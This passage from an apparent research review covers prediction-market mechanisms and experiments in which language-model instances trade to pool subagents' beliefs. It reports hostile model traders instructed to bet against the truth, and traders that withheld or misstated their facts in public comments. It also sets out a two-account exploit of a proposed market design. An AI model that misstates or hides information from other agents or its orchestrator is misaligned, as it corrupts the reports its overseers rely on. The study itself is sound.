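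Manifold markets recovered faster when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, with 47% of the gap closing within a week, compared with 23% for other questions. This fits the idea that an outside estimate helps traders recognise a wrong price, though the difference was only marginally significant. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% of the gap closed, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets could explain the pattern.

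Traders also stood to make little money from correcting the prices. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point change would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2 in donations. Near a price of 50%, a trader who reversed a $2 shock could expect to gain only about 10 cents. The result therefore doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, whose argument depends on manipulation increasing the profit from being informed.

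In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price by 4 points in each of 110 Manifold markets where people could cash out their winnings. Each move cost $15.72 on average, and they followed the markets for about a week. Prices again moved only part of the way back. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, 43% of the gap closed, compared with 51% in similar markets from the main experiment. Switching from charity donations to cash therefore made no obvious difference.

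Rasooly and Rozzi give two reasons why a price shock can last. Traders may treat the new price as evidence and change their own credences, and cautious traders with limited money may not bet enough to reverse the shock. In a simulation with 11 traders who learned nothing from the price, the price still moved only about 40% of the way back.

The same thing happens in the earlier LMSR model, where traders have exponential utility and fixed credences. If a manipulator buys shares and keeps them, a fraction b/(b + T) of the resulting change in log-odds remains after everyone else has finished trading, where T is the sum of the other traders' risk tolerances. If the other traders are ten subagents with a tolerance of 10 each, half the change remains when b = 100 and 9% remains when b = 10.

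A small b doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes the manipulator's first push cheaper. To change the final log-odds by d, the manipulator has to buy d(b + T) shares, so manipulation is harder when honest subagents are more numerous or willing to take larger risks.

These experiments used small, single shocks. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a very large shock might fail because traders wouldn't find it credible. They also suggest that a manipulator who made repeated bets of different sizes might do better than they did.

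### DAGGRE and SciCast

The markets so far each priced a single question, while DAGGRE and SciCast let the public bet on how questions were connected. Both received funding from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) describe DAGGRE as a market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims open at a time and about 300 users a month. They planned about 1,000 claims and 3,000 users a month for its successor, SciCast, which covered science and technology.

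A hundred yes-or-no claims have about 10^30 joint outcomes. According to *See our combo markets*, a post on Hanson's blog, DAGGRE kept its prices exactly consistent across all its questions, while other markets for combined bets allowed often large contradictions. DAGGRE used the junction-tree method described earlier.

Deciding which links to include was harder. In *We can do low treewidth combinatorial prediction markets*, Hanson wrote that users would need ways to add and delete links, and that a satisfactory solution was still far off. SciCast let users add links if they made large enough bets. It also used a simpler check of whether a person could cover their losses when that person's bets overlapped on too many questions. The simpler check was safe, but it could tie up money the person was certain to get back.

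These projects showed that a joint market can run in public with hundreds of linked questions, but they are much weaker evidence that the links improved the forecasts. Laskey and colleagues tested their market makers for speed and memory use, in simulated tournaments where 30 artificial users each bet on a favourite team. A test of accuracy would need to compare the market's forecasts with a simple average of the same people's forecasts. It would also need to count conditional bets, because if people bet only on single events, their trades provide no information about how those events are connected.

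*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) used laboratory experiments to compare simple markets, two kinds of combinatorial market, people forecasting alone, and two ways of combining those individual forecasts. The larger experiment had six traders and eight yes-or-no variables, which gives 256 joint outcomes. Hanson wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2008) that laboratory experiments had confirmed the accuracy of combinatorial markets for smaller outcome spaces, but that many computational problems remained for larger ones.

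People may also need help expressing complicated bets. For the 2012 US elections, Lahaie, Dudík and colleagues built an interface that guided users through millions of possible predictions (*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*). Language models should be able to write such bets more easily, but they may still be wrong about how the events are connected.

### Contradictory prices on Polymarket

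Polymarket is a large platform where people bet with cryptocurrency. It matches buyers with sellers, and no market maker keeps its prices consistent. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues searched its records from April 2024 to April 2025 for trades that exploited contradictory prices (*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*). They estimated that these trades made about $40 million in profit, nearly all of it from contradictions within individual markets.

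| Where the prices clashed | Example | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one claim | They cost 0.55 and 0.40, but one of them must pay 1 | $10.6 million |
| Several outcomes of one event | Three candidates' "yes" prices sum to 1.10 | $29.0 million |
| Two logically linked markets | A party's win costs 0.50, but all its possible winning margins together cost 0.45 | $0.1 million |

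The most profitable strategy, which earned $17.3 million, was to buy "no" on several outcomes of the same event. Suppose three candidates have "yes" prices of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.25, and "no" prices of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75. Buying one "no" share on each costs 1.90. Exactly two candidates will lose, so the shares pay 2, for a profit of 0.10.

Some of the $40 million may not have been true arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped a user's purchases if they happened within about an hour. Suppose someone bought "yes" at 0.40, news raised its price to 0.60, and the same person then bought "no" at 0.40. This would count as arbitrage, even if the two prices had summed to 1 at every moment. The researchers also counted trades as arbitrage when the trader had skipped very unlikely outcomes, which leaves a small risk of loss.

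The small figure for linked markets may understate how incoherent their prices were, because Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets with the same general topic and end date. Almost all the links they found were among 305 markets on the 2024 US election, which form 46,360 pairs. A language model labelled 1,576 of these pairs as dependent, an automatic check reduced them to 374, and the researchers confirmed 13 by hand. They counted a pair only if a set of outcomes in one market was equivalent to a set in the other, which leaves out one-way links, such as a team having to win its semifinal to win the final.

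An orchestrator that asked a model to list the links between subagents' claims could have the same problem. Even on single markets, where exactly one outcome can be true, the model in this study, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, listed the possibilities correctly in only 101 of 124 usable answers. Current models would probably do better, but a false link in a joint market would rule out outcomes that could happen.

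Arbitrage corrects inconsistent prices, but at other traders' expense. The ten most successful accounts made $8.2 million from arbitrage, about a fifth of the total, and some of the biggest traded so often that they were probably automated. A single LMSR over all the outcomes would not have allowed these profits.

### Adding claims to a running market

Subagents often discover new questions while they work, but a standard LMSR needs a complete list of outcomes at the start. Brown and McCormick tried to build a combinatorial LMSR that users could extend during trading. They tested their code numerically, but not with live users.

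Adding an unrelated claim splits each existing outcome into two, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. Both copies keep the old outcome's shares, so every weight in the price formula appears twice. Existing prices therefore stay the same, and the new claim starts at 0.5. The cost function rises by b ln 2, which is 69.3 when b = 100, and the user who adds the claim pays this amount. The number of outcomes doubles with each new claim, so 30 claims produce about a billion.

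Brown and McCormick want the fee to discourage spam, but it does little to deter users from adding obviously false claims that will be settled. A user who adds such a claim can immediately lower its price from 0.5 to 0.01 and gain 68.3 when it is settled as false. The net cost is about 1, and the user's money is tied up until then.

Links between claims are harder to add. Brown and McCormick treat each link as another claim that people can bet on. In their standard version, A and B can't both be true if the link is true, which leaves seven possible outcomes for the three claims instead of eight. The table shows three ways of adding such a link when A and B start out independent, each with a price of 0.5.

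| Method | Price of A | Price of "A and B" | Price of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the link is added | 0.50 | 0.25 | None |
| Give all seven outcomes equal weight | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Start the link with a large negative number of shares | 0.50 | 0.25 | Almost 0 |
| Use the golden ratio | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Equal weights change the price of A even though nobody has learned anything about it. Negative shares avoid this, but they expose the sponsor to a much larger loss if the link is true. When b = 100, starting at −10b shares increases the possible loss by up to about 1,000.

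Brown and McCormick found the third method by experimenting with numbers and had not proved why it works, but the algebra for a single link is short. An outcome's weight is multiplied by the golden ratio φ (about 1.618) once for each of A, B and the link that is true in it. Because φ² = φ + 1, the seven weights sum to 1 + 3φ + 3φ² = 6φ + 4. The outcomes in which A is true have a total weight of φ + 2φ² = 3φ + 2, exactly half of that sum. But the price of "A and B" still falls from 0.25 to 0.19, so anyone holding that combination loses money on paper for no good reason.

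To limit the computation, Brown and McCormick propose splitting a large network into parts that share one claim. When that claim's price changes in one part, the market would adjust it in the other. A hundred claims in groups of about ten would require tracking roughly 10,000 outcomes instead of 10^30. Their tests gave very close approximations, but they expect errors when the links form loops.

### Features that traders could exploit

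Brown and McCormick also wanted to give more influence to people who explain their reasoning, through "restaking", but could not find a safe way to build it. A trader would restake by saying, for example, "I believe A, but I would change my mind if B were true." The trader would gain influence on A if B later became less likely and the link between A and B became more credible. Others could bet that the trader would not really change their mind.

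In one version, a trader who held A and bought shares in the link would normally push down the price of A, so the system created extra shares of A to restore its price. It paid for them by slightly reducing everyone's holdings. Two cooperating accounts could exploit this in four steps:

1. The second account starts with a large holding of A.
2. The first account buys the link, which triggers the system's support for A.
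3. The second account sells its shares of A at the supported price.
4. The first account sells the link, whose price has risen sharply.

The two accounts take money from the other traders without contributing any information. An ordinary LMSR prevents this because its charges depend only on the total holdings before and after a trade. If a group of accounts trades and then returns to its original holdings while nobody else trades, its payments add up to zero. The extra shares broke that rule. Brown and McCormick let traders borrow to buy more of A in their other version, but found no way to call in the loans that was safe from similar attacks.

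A restaking bonus would also encourage people to invent bad arguments. Someone could add the claim that water freezes at −10°C, link it to A, promise to change their mind about A if the claim were true, and collect the bonus when the claim's price fell. To prevent this, the bonus must be worth no more than spending the new claim's fee directly on A. With b = 100, that fee of 69.3 would raise A from 0.5 to 0.75, so even a bonus within this limit could be fairly large.

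An orchestrator could avoid many of these attacks by controlling which accounts exist and who may add claims. It can also read subagents' explanations directly, so it has less need for a market that rewards explanations. It would still have to handle the growing number of outcomes and choose a fair starting price for each link.

### From people to model instances

The market maker's arithmetic is the same for people and language models, so a small distortion will cost little to create, and traders with limited budgets will not fully reverse it. But people and models can differ in how closely they watch prices. The Manifold markets averaged 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets, and some had seen no trading in the previous 24 hours. An orchestrator can make every subagent check every price, although each check uses computation.

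It can also ask each subagent for a credence before showing it the price, so the subagent has an independent estimate to compare with the market's. Subagents still shouldn't ignore the price altogether. In the earlier example, the second subagent could reach the correct answer of 0.94 only by treating the first one's price as evidence. But if a manipulator had set that price, the same reasoning would have spread the error.

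Language models seem to share at least some of people's difficulties with reading prices. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* reports that language models struggled when a problem required more than two levels of reasoning about what others knew, a limit close to the one found in people. Telling the models which factors had helped in earlier markets did not improve the results.

Results from human markets may also overstate how well markets of AI agents would work, because people's knowledge varies more than that of copies of one model. People on public platforms also choose questions they think they know something about. In the 2006 laboratory experiment, honest traders could offset the manipulators' bias because they did not share it. Copies with the same bias from training would have no reason to bet against it.

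## Experiments with language models trading in scoring-rule markets

In two studies from 2026, groups of language models traded in LMSR markets. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the economist Spyros Galanis gave three traders different clues to the same question and checked whether the price came to reflect all of them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, James Begin, Brendan Gho and colleagues had ten copies of one model trade on questions where every copy had the same information.

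### Three traders with separate clues

Galanis's traders bet on whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on three facts, A, B and C, such as whether sales in a certain country exceed 1 million. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. All the traders know the rule that connects the facts to the answer, but each knows only one or two of the facts. They take turns in an LMSR with b = 100, and each starts with £1,000. The prompt shows how far trades of various sizes would move the price, so the models don't have to calculate this.

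The experiment has four versions. The table's last column shows the price after each trader's first turn, assuming all traders reason correctly, move the price to their own credence, and know that the others do the same.

| Version | The claim is true if | Each trader knows | Actual facts | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | One fact | All true | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are true | One fact | C is false | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
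| Hard | All three are true | One fact | All true | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true | Two facts | All true | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the easy version, the first trader knows that A is true, so the claim fails only if B and C are both false, and the trader sets the price to its credence of 0.75. If A had been false, it would have set the price to 0.25. The second trader can therefore infer that A is true, and because it also knows that B is true, it raises the price to 1. All four claims are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that rational traders will eventually reach the right price in every version.

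### Reasoning about a trade that didn't happen

In the very hard version, the first trader knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. All three facts are true, so the claim that exactly two are true is false. Any two traders could find the answer by sharing what they know, but inferring it from prices takes several steps.

The first trader sees that B and C are true. The claim is then true if and only if A is false, so the trader sets the price to 0.5. If B and C had both been false, the claim would have been impossible and the trader would have set the price to 0, so everyone can now infer that at least one of B and C is true.

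The second trader sees that A and C are true. Its credence is also 0.5, so it leaves the price unchanged. To learn anything from this, the third trader must consider what the second would have done in each possible case.

| What the second trader might have seen | What it would infer about B | Price it would set |
|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | B could be true or false | 0.5 |
| A false, C true | B could be true or false | 0.5 |
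| A true, C false | B must be true, so exactly two facts are true | 1 |
| A false, C false | B must be true, so only one fact is true | 0 |

Because the price stayed at 0.5, C must be true. The third trader already knows that A and B are true, so it should lower the price to 0. To do this, it must reason about what the second trader learned from the first trader's price.

Galanis based this version on a well-known puzzle in which three girls each try to work out the colour of their own hat from the fact that the others can't name theirs. When he asked the models about the puzzle in separate sessions, they described it fairly accurately. Judging by their comments during the markets, none of them noticed the connection.

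### Good medians and expensive failures

Galanis ran the first 1,772 markets in January 2026. He used eight models, ranging from one with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 3 Flash, in twelve teams of three. Eight teams each consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four combined different models. The markets lasted three, six or nine turns and started at a price of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

Across all the markets, the median final price implied a probability of 0.91 for the true answer. The median was almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, where traders had little to infer from one another, and 0.73 in the hard version. It was 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the very hard version, where traders had the most to infer.

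The averages look much worse than the medians because in some markets the traders pushed the price of the true answer almost to zero. Traders lost an average of 46 each, or about 138 per market. On average, the first trader lost 58, the second lost 100, and the third made about 20. Traders in an LMSR profit as a group only if they raise the price of the true answer, so their combined loss means that the average market ended with a worse forecast, by the logarithmic score, than its arbitrary starting price.

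The table shows how much the markets gained from trading. It compares the average squared error in Galanis's markets, including a later set with stronger models, to the squared error they would have had if the last trader had ignored everyone else and set the price to the credence that its own facts justify.

| Version | Last trader ignores the others | January 2026 markets | April 2026 markets |
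|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Very hard | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

In January, the markets did worse than this simple rule in every version except the hard one. Their success in the hard version may be partly luck, because each version always used the same true facts. Teams of less capable models tended to end near a price of 0.75 in both the hard version, where the right price was 1, and the very hard version, where it was 0. A general tendency to buy "yes" would look like good reasoning in the hard version and bad reasoning in the very hard one.

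### What changed the results

Neither letting traders post public comments nor running longer markets had a measurable effect on accuracy. Galanis calculated that the experiment would probably have detected fairly small effects of either. Telling traders to maximise their profit over the whole market, rather than in the current turn, also had no measurable effect, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

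The effect of the starting price is less certain. Galanis found no effect on average, but the experiment was too weak to rule one out. In the very hard version, the worst fifth of markets ended with larger errors when they had started closer to the truth.

More capable teams made fewer very large errors. Galanis measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, and the teams' scores on this index ranged from 7 to 46. Higher scores greatly reduced the average logarithmic error but had no measurable effect on the median. A trader's profits rose with its own score and fell with the average score of its team.

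Galanis ran another 1,728 markets in which the prompt summarised his findings from the first set, such as which trading position was the most profitable and which features had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy did not measurably improve, and the traders became more likely to withhold or misstate their facts in public.

This secrecy may explain why the comments helped so little. The traders' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. Another model judged whether each comment revealed what the trader knew. By its judgments, comments were more honest in turns 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that all the traders knew would last nine turns. Those turns always belonged to the third trader, so its position could be part of the reason. But the first two traders showed little or no extra honesty on their own last turns, when revealing their facts could no longer hurt them. Galanis concludes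 that the models weren't planning ahead.

An orchestrator could avoid some of this by requiring each subagent to report its evidence separately from its trades. In Galanis's task, a short program could then calculate the answer without a market. A market would be more useful where evidence is too long or too vague to pass on in full, but Galanis's clues were all simple yes-or-no facts.

### Stronger models hedge

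In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He counted a market as successful if its final price was within 0.1 of the correct price, as hedging if it was within about 0.1 of 0.5, and as confidently wrong if it was off by more than 0.9. Each table cell gives the January figure, then the April figure.

| Version | Successful | Hedging | Confidently wrong |
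|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69%, 81% | 4%, 0% | 6%, 0% |
| Medium | 69%, 100% | 5%, 0% | 15%, 0% |
| Hard | 44%, 51% | 8%, 8% | 26%, 19% |
| Very hard | 19%, 17% | 38%, 66% | 30%, 10% |

The stronger models solved the medium version every time and did somewhat better on the easy and hard ones. In the very hard version, prices near 0.5 replaced most of the confidently wrong ones, but the markets reached the right price no more often. Each trader's own facts justify a credence of 0.5, so a market that ends there may not have combined any of the traders' information. Still, an orchestrator would be less likely to act on a badly wrong price.

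The hard version is more worrying in practice, because about a fifth of the stronger models' markets were still confidently wrong. Its claim is true only if three separate findings all hold, and tasks often depend on their parts in this way. Developers have released more capable models since April, so these failure rates may already be out of date.

### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues studied a market where the traders had no separate clues. Their main traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each question came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and offered one correct and one incorrect answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds in an LMSR market with b = 100. Each started with $100 and carried its balance from one question to the next over a trial of 50 questions.

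The copies tended to be wrong on the same questions, with an average error correlation of ρ = 0.70. To show what this means, Begin and colleagues borrowed a formula from survey sampling. If N forecasters' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

With n independent forecasters, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

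n = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For ten copies with ρ = 0.70, n is about 1.4. As the number of copies N grows, n approaches 1/ρ, or about 1.43, so even a thousand copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters.

Larger markets were indeed no more accurate.

| Number of copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, with no market | 70.2% |
| 5 | 67.6% |
| 10 | 68.0% |
| 20 | 66.0% |
| 40 | 69.6% |

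Begin and colleagues also report another result for ten honest copies, 67.6%, and say that the market fails to match a single copy. But the evidence doesn't show that trading reduced accuracy, because the margins of error, 5.2 points for the market and 1.7 for the single copy, make the ranges overlap. In another test, ten honest copies scored 70.4%. It is safer to conclude that the market gave no visible benefit over asking the model once.

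### What the correlation measures

When copies of a model answer separately, the correlation between their errors mostly measures how consistently the model repeats itself. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question has an error correlation of 1, whether it is right 50% or 95% of the time. A high correlation means that asking again will add little, but it doesn't indicate how good the first answer was.

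The 0.70 correlation also comes from markets in which some traders were hostile and everyone saw the current price before answering. In markets with only honest copies, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.68. When copies answered alone, it was 0.59, which gives 1.6 effective forecasters out of ten. The practical conclusion is much the same, but the 1.4 derived from the 0.70 correlation is at the low end of the study's estimates.

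TruthfulQA may also inflate the correlation. Its questions target false beliefs that models pick up from training text, and copies of a model would share those beliefs. Subagents that read different files could have much less correlated errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence against running many copies on identical information, but it can't show how well a market combines separate findings.

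The formula describes a simple average, and Begin and colleagues did not derive it from LMSR prices. In their markets, a copy's influence also depended on its stated confidence, how much money it had and when it traded. They acknowledge this and treat the formula as an approximation.

A fixed rule decided how much each copy bet. The copy stated an answer and a confidence, and the rule spent a share of the copy's wealth equal to the confidence minus the current price. With $100 and a confidence of 0.95, a copy facing a price of 0.5 spends $45 and raises the price to 0.68. A trader that cared only about expected profit would spend the full $100 and raise the price to 0.82. The copies nearly always stated confidences between 0.9 and 1, however accurate they were, so those numbers carried little useful information about their doubts.

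A different betting rule might have produced better results, though no rule could supply evidence that none of the copies had. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replays prediction-market data with one fixed forecaster and finds materially better outcomes from choosing which bets to make, how much to stake and how to limit risk.

### Does preference training cause the correlation?

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models rated more highly. They tested one such method, direct preference optimization, by comparing the same model before and after it.

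| Model | Error correlation before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56, 0.80 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47, 0.75 | 67.9%, 78.1% |
| Princeton model, 8 billion parameters | 0.18, 0.64 | 54.3%, 58.8% |

The two Tulu comparisons are more convincing than the one using the Princeton model, because that model was barely better than guessing before preference training, and random guesses have little correlation.

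These comparisons are good evidence that this kind of training makes copies of a model err together more often. But part of the increase could come from the model becoming more consistent. Begin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0.3 to 1.0. The correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, and accuracy barely changed.

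A model with a higher correlation can still be the better choice. The larger Tulu model became 10 points more accurate after preference training, so a designer who went back to the earlier version would gain variety but probably lose more through less accurate answers.

### Mixing models and roles

Using different models makes the errors less correlated. Across four families of similar size, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Begin and colleagues calculate that ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

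That calculation treats all ten agents as if they came from different families. With five copies of Llama and five of Qwen2.5, 20 of the 45 pairs would be copies of the same model. If the mixed pairs have the average correlation of 0.40, the overall average is about 0.49, which gives 1.9 effective forecasters. Ten models from ten families would do better, but adding more such models could not raise the number of effective forecasters above 2.5.

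Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, worked almost as well, reducing the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Giving the copies a wide range of temperatures reduced the correlation by a similar amount, but accuracy was 66.0%.

None of these changes gives the agents new evidence about the question. Sending each subagent to different sources might reduce the correlation more, but the study didn't test this.

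### Hostile traders

Begin and colleagues also told some copies to identify the truth and then bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which agents read one another's arguments and then answer again.

| Honest and hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

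The market did better than debate when most agents were hostile, and worse when most were honest. One likely reason is that money carried over between questions. Hostile traders who lost their early bets had less to spend on later ones, while hostile debaters could keep arguing as forcefully as before.

The hostile copies may not have been very effective, however. If they had always chosen the opposite of what an honest copy would choose, their errors would have correlated at about −0.70 with those of honest copies. The actual correlation was −0.33, which suggests that this small model often failed to follow the instruction. A more capable hostile agent could do more damage.

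In another test, hostile traders skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was already above 0.65. With two honest and eight hostile traders, accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves, because it is expensive to overturn a confident price. But the researchers imposed the rule on the models. It removed nearly half of the hostile traders' bets, all in cases where the price already favoured the true answer. An agent with something to gain from a false price would have no reason to skip those bets.

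### Market making by argument

Two experiments from 2025 use market terms but have no LMSR and no group of traders. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model act as market maker and another as trader. The market maker answers a question and gives a probability. The trader then writes an argument meant to move this probability as much as possible, and the market maker answers again. The exchange stops after ten answers, or when the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other.

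The trader buys no shares and can't lose money. Its goal is only to change the probability, so a persuasive falsehood works as well as a true argument. An LMSR trader, by contrast, earns money only by moving the price towards the actual outcome. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models would act in good faith and did not test deceptive traders.

One experiment compared the market maker's first and last answers for 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 points for models in the Qwen family, depending on the question set. Gains in the GPT and Llama families were mostly smaller, and both families became slightly less accurate on questions about justice. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

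Some of the gains could come from giving the model several chances to answer. Comparing first and last answers can't separate this from the effect of the trader's arguments. A better control would let the same model reconsider its answer the same number of times without a trader. The experiment also involved persuading only one model, so it provides little evidence about combining the knowledge of many.

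### Model judges that place bets

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would correctly answer 100 mathematics and logic questions. In some runs, the three predicting models only predicted success or failure. In others, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency on each prediction, starting with 1 million. A correct prediction won the amount staked, and a wrong one lost it.

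The judges were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't. With only nine runs of each kind, the difference could be chance (p = 0.089). The size of the bets was more informative.

| Amount staked | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

An orchestrator could use stakes like these to decide which judgments to trust. But the judges who didn't bet gave only yes-or-no predictions, so Todasco's experiment can't show that betting reveals confidence better than asking for a probability. The payment also isn't a proper scoring rule, because a judge that cared only about expected winnings would bet the maximum on anything it thought more likely than not.

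The judges who bet improved by 12 points between the first and last rounds, compared with 3 points for the others. Much of what the judges had to learn was which models were weak. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A judge who always predicted success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time, which is better than the judges' overall average in either condition.

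Each judge bet against the house at fixed odds. The judges had no shared price through which they could learn from one another's bets, so the experiment did not combine their opinions.

### Has anyone tested a joint distribution?

These experiments all price or judge one question at a time, so none of them tests whether language models can use a market to build a coherent distribution over many connected claims.

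*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) comes closest to an experiment with language models trading in a scoring-rule market. Instances of Claude Opus 4.8 bet on which of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no facts is true. Each agent divides its money among the combinations, and everyone who bet on the right one shares the whole pool in proportion to their bets on it. This is a parimutuel market, the kind used at racetracks, with no automated market maker.

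In one set of markets, three agents observed the same fact, one of them perfectly and the others through sensors that were wrong 10% or 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. This agrees with the theory that betting markets move wealth towards the best-informed traders.

Luck mattered more when agents had the same information. In another set of runs, two agents saw the same fact and should have ended with equal wealth, but did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents often bet everything they had, so one bad bet could ruin one copy and leave the other rich. An internal market that carries wealth from one question to the next would need to limit bets, or an agent's wealth could reflect luck rather than skill.

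The agents bet on complete combinations, but the market had no good way to combine facts known to different agents. They saw the odds from the previous round but not one another's current bets. Suppose three agents have equal wealth, two of them know that the first fact is true, and the third knows that the second fact is true. If each spreads its money evenly over the four combinations it considers possible, only half the pool goes to combinations in which both facts are true, even though the agents together know that both are.

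Qian also asked single instances for their credences, sometimes showing one instance all the clues. In one case, each of two clues was uninformative alone, but together they determined the answer, like the two coins in the earlier example. An instance that saw both clues recovered about 90% of the available information, while multiplying the credences of two instances that had each seen only one clue recovered none of it. Even when the clues were useful separately, the combined credences sometimes differed considerably from those of an instance that had seen all of them.

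Other recent designs leave the same gap. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gives private signals to ten instances of GPT-5.2, but they trade through an order book, which matches buyers with sellers. In its pilot runs, agents instructed to avoid risk mostly kept their money out of the market. A designer who uses risk aversion to stop any one subagent from setting the price would have to watch for this. Brown and McCormick's market prices linked claims with an LMSR, but they tested only its code.

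Galanis's hardest task would be a good first test of a combinatorial market. His traders could bet only on the final claim, so they had to hint at what they knew by moving its price. In a combinatorial market, as in the earlier two-coin example, they could also bet on A, B and C. The first trader would raise the prices of B and C to nearly 1, the second would do the same for A, and the price of "exactly two facts are true" would fall almost to 0 before the third trader traded. No published experiment with language models seems to have tried this.

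## Experiments with repair, averaging, debate and wagers

An internal market needs a market maker, a budget for every subagent and several rounds of trading, so it has to outperform simpler ways of combining the same answers to be worth using. Nobody seems to have compared a market with these methods on linked claims. But researchers have tested several of the simpler methods separately, and the results suggest how much a market could improve on them.

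### How often models contradict each other

Kotawala measured how often contradictions appear when different models answer different parts of a question. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 469 groups of linked questions. Some groups paired a claim with its negation, and others contained two claims and their conjunction ("A and B") or disjunction ("A or B"). The rest were partitions, lists of claims of which exactly one is true, such as claims that each name a different candidate as the winner of an election.

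Every model answered every question, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent within each group. He then chose at random which model's answer to use for each question. Doing this four times per group gave 1,876 sets of credences, in which any contradiction could come only from mixing the models' answers.

The table shows how often the mixed credences were incoherent and how far they were, on average, from the nearest coherent ones. The last column comes from a control that used four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the four models.

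| Kind of group | Incoherent | Average distance, four models | Average distance, four runs of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| Negation | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| Disjunction | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Conjunction | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 |

In a partition of four claims, a distance of 0.1 means that the credences sum to 1.2 or 0.8. Partitions clash most often because their credences must sum to exactly 1, while a conjunction allows a range. If A has a credence of 0.6 and B has 0.7, any credence from 0.3 to 0.6 for "A and B" is coherent. The figure for negations understates how often different models clash, because a quarter of the draws gave both questions to the same model, which could not contradict itself.

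Copies of one model still clashed, though less than different models did. Removing the randomness from the model's answers by setting the temperature to zero did not reliably help. The average distance fell to 0.025 for partitions but rose to 0.096 for negations.

Stronger models made smaller contradictions, but not fewer. Kotawala repeated the test on the partitions with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning turned off), DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Their credences were incoherent in 97.8% of cases, but the average distance from coherence over all partitions fell from 0.118 to 0.072, and more than half of the sets were within 0.05.

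### When local coherence is enough

Kotawala's theorem on when such clashes can occur has a geometric interpretation. In the earlier election example, each credence on its own can be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs fill a square, but the coherent pairs fill only a triangle inside it.

Local coherence guarantees overall coherence exactly when the coherent set contains every combination of locally coherent answers. If a combination is missing, each subagent could give its part of that combination and be locally coherent, even though the answers together are incoherent.

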